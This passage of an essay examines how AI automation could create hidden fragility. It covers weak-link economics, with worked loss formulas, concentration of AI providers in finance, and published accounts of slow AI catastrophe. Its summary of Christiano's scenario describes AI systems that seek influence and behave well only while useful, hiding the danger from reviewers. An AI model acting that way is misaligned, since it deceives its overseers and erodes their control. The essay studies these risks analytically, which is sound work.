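Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, it can't make up for it at all, so the scarcest task limits output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in all the tasks software now does, about 2% of the US economy, would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise it by only 18%.

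Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, attributes a more alarming pair of figures to the same model. If tasks worth 1% of the economy become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%, but if they become a tenth as productive, it falls by 68% "on impact". Neely took the figures from a November 15 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Jones and Tonetti issued a new version of the paper on November 23. The main results listed in their March 2026 draft are about growth and don't include such a loss.

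The model's formula can produce it, though. If tasks with a share s of the economy have their productivity multiplied by m, and everything else stays where it is, then:

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s + s × m^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With s at 1% and m at one tenth, the loss is 68% if σ is 0.2 and 39% if σ is 0.3, the March draft's baseline.

| Elasticity σ | Gain if the tasks become ten times as productive | Immediate loss if they become a tenth as productive | Loss once people and equipment have moved |
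|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25% | 68% | 6.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.43% | 39% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.91% | 8.3% | 4.2% |

The size of the loss is therefore very sensitive to σ, which nobody knows precisely. Jones and Tonetti support their choice of σ with estimates of how easily companies substitute machines for workers, and treat those estimates as an upper limit. Most fall between 0.3 and 0.7, but they describe industries adjusting over years. In a sudden failure, people have less time to improvise, which would make σ lower, though stocks of finished goods might cover the first few days.

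Both the size and the direction of the asymmetry depend on the model's assumptions, though Neely argues that only the size does. The loss from failures exceeds the gain from improvements only if the tasks are hard to replace with one another. If σ is 1, the gain and the loss are both about 2.3%, and if σ is 2, the gain is 4.4% and the loss is 1.4%.

The last column of the table matters most for catastrophic risk. It assumes that people and equipment can move freely to wherever they are most useful, which changes the formula to:

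new output ÷ old output = (1 − s + s × m^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.2, about 6% of the economy's resources would then go to the broken tasks instead of 1%, and the loss would shrink from 68% to about 6%. Most of the 68% loss therefore comes from the time before anyone can step in, which could be long if the only people who could do the work by hand have retired.

Jones and Tonetti's model can't be used for this part because they assume that once machines have taken over a task, people never take it back ("no de-automation"). They consider this reasonable for periods of a decade or more, and it probably is for studying growth. But a manual fallback is de-automation, so the assumption rules out what an organization would try in an emergency.

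Neely gives two recent examples of weak links in aviation. A new router at a radio facility in Arkansas flooded the US aviation network with data and led to a nationwide ground stop. Days later, Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed, delaying more than 1,000 flights while crews used manual workarounds. Both cases show that one failure can disrupt a large operation. But neither seems to have involved AI errors building up unseen, and at Delta people could still do the work, though more slowly.

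Some critics think the model makes bottlenecks too hard to work around. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, partly because automation could come sooner. If weak links are easier to work around than the model assumes, the economy should also lose less when one fails.

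Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that weak links may slow AI's benefits but speed up its risks. Jones's example is a bad actor who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such an attack could be catastrophic even if no slack had run out, because an attacker can break a link that was in good condition.

### Depending on the same few providers

The same step can break at many organizations at once if they share an AI provider. Financial authorities have studied this risk more than most, because banks already have to report which outside companies they depend on.

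In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described two ways AI could cause trouble for many banks at once. One is an outage at a provider that leaves them unable to deliver services such as urgent payments. The other is a flaw in a widely used model that leads them to misjudge the same risk and lend too much to the wrong borrowers. The committee compared this second case with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when much of the industry mispriced risk together. The second case is much closer to the argument about slack, because a shared misjudgment can look like good business for years, while an outage is noticed immediately.

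In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, three companies accounted for 44% of the model providers that financial firms named. Even that figure could understate how much firms depend on the same models. If an insurer buys its main claims system from one vendor and its backup from another, and both vendors use the same underlying model, the insurer has a single point of failure even though its list of suppliers shows two companies. Choosing a backup that uses a different model would help less than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes.

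The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a report on monitoring AI in October 2025. It suggests indicators of how critical an AI service is to a firm, how concentrated the providers are and how easily the firm could switch. It also found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked comparable data. The indicators would help test whether organizations could fail together, but they are less useful for finding out whether employees are correcting more errors than they used to, or could still do the work without the AI.

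Regulators have begun to supervise some providers directly. In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models. Britain has similar powers, but in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet used them on any company. The committee also called for stress tests designed around AI.

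Concentration is more dangerous when there is no time to react. A RAND paper on integrating AI into the economy and government opens by quoting the sociologist Charles Perrow on complexity and coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. A bank that can wait a day for its AI provider to recover is less exposed than one that relies on its provider to approve payments every second, even if both use the same model.

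### Three accounts of slow catastrophe

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The argument about slack falls between them, because damage builds gradually and then causes sudden harm. Three well-known accounts of AI catastrophe resemble this argument, though they rely on hidden compensation to different degrees.

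Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published "What failure looks like" in 2019. Its first half describes a scenario in which people train AI to pursue what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what they want, which is less crime. For a while they notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it. As the world becomes more complicated, correcting the measures becomes too hard, and people gradually lose control while the figures keep improving. The early corrections are a kind of human backstop that keeps the arrangement looking acceptable. But the figures look good mainly because AI is optimizing them, and they would look good even if nobody corrected the measures.

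In the second half, some AI systems end up seeking influence and behave well as long as that is useful to them. Then a shock such as a war or a cyberattack sets off a series of automation failures from which people can't recover. This ending resembles decompensation, but here the AI's own good behavior hides the danger, and more reviewers with more time might not find it.

One of Christiano's smaller points is the argument that slack masks failures, applied to a whole society. He expected that society might not pay for prevention until it had a clear warning, and that if people are good at stopping small failures early, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

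The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In accumulative risks, many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society's resilience until an event that society could once have survived causes it to collapse. This resilience is similar to slack in an organization.

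Whether problems are hidden matters less in this account, because people can already see surveillance and job losses and often argue about them. They may still fail to act because they treat each problem separately or can't agree on a response. If so, the better measurement that would help the claims office wouldn't be enough. Kasirzadeh uses the scenario to argue that such a collapse is possible, and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

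"Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, relies on a different mechanism. It argues that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want, and people have less power to make them care. This could happen while the economy is growing fast.

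All of this could happen even if the AI did its work perfectly. It also doesn't require a threshold, since people's influence could simply keep shrinking. Hidden compensation plays only a small part, through officials and employees who refuse or soften harmful orders. Nobody planned this safeguard, and it disappears when AI does their jobs.

Kasneci and Kasneci are closer to the original argument, because they worry that professions and whole societies, as well as companies, could become worse at catching errors. One concern is that AI-generated material will pollute the information that people and later models use to check facts. They describe their diagram of this process as schematic and not based on estimates.

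### Competition, early warnings and better AI

A society has slack that a single company lacks, because when one company fails, its competitors can take over its customers. If one of the 20 insurers fails, the other 19 each need to handle about 5% more work. If each has 20% spare capacity, they can absorb three failures, which would mean about 18% more work for each remaining insurer, but not a fourth, which would raise that to 25%. So competition protects society well against scattered failures, but much less well against several at once.

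Competition can also gradually reduce slack. An insurer that pays for reviewers it rarely needs has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and until something goes wrong, customers see only the price. They would leave a company whose errors reached them, but masking keeps most errors from reaching them.

Companies could also learn from each other's early failures. Suppose 20 insurers each have an AI whose errors start at 200 a week and grow by ten a week, and their correction desks can handle between 300 and 900 errors a week. The smallest desk would fill up in week 10 and the largest in week 70, so most insurers would have months to learn from the first ones whose desks filled up. If they had all followed the same vendor's advice and built desks for 500, every desk would fill up in week 30, and no insurer would have an earlier failure to learn from.

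This objection is strong because real organizations differ a great deal. Most recent AI problems that became public did so long before anything like a society-wide failure. However, a warning helps only if the company that fails makes the cause known and others believe it applies to them. Aviation has investigators whose job is to make that happen, but many industries that use AI have nothing comparable.

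Better AI might also repair what earlier AI damaged. AI coding assistants already remove about as many code smells as they add. A company whose AI fails could switch to another model in hours or days, whereas training new clerks would take months. If AI can fix these failures, it matters less that people have lost the skill, and the premise that recovery is slow becomes much weaker.

A new model may be unavailable to repair an old one's failures if both rely on a cloud provider that has failed, or if the power is out. Someone also has to recognize that the old model was wrong and judge whether the new one is right. But models are improving quickly, so an argument that assumes only people can make the repairs could become outdated before people's repair skills do.

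### Evidence for the additional premises

| Premise | Evidence so far | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The failing work is essential | Outages have stopped flights and payments within hours | That accumulating AI errors could stop an essential service for long |
| Many organizations decline together | Financial firms rely on a small number of providers | That their ability to catch errors is falling at the same time |
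| Reserves are shared | Hospitals ran short of masks together in 2020 | How much companies' fallback plans for AI overlap |
| Recovery is slow | A few studies suggest that individuals lose practice | That a whole profession could become unable to recover |

The claim that recovery would be slow has the weakest support, although slow recovery is what separates a catastrophe from an expensive disruption. The Polish colonoscopy study covered only 19 doctors over three months. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how the loss of skills could spread through an economy. In the model, automating entry-level work raises productivity immediately, but younger workers miss the chance to learn skills that nobody writes down, which can reduce long-term growth. Slower growth is far less severe than collapse.

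Rohde also argues that companies' separate decisions to hire fewer people add up to wider fragility, much as the capability trap creates fragility inside one company. But he expects the process to differ between countries depending on their labor protections, welfare systems and regulation. Those differences would make it less likely that all countries reach their limits at the same time, and would leave some with skilled people who could help the others.

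Authorities could test part of this directly. The Bank of England already runs exercises in which much of the financial sector rehearses the same crisis. If every bank had to manage without its main AI provider on the same simulated day, the exercise would show how many relied on the same backup.
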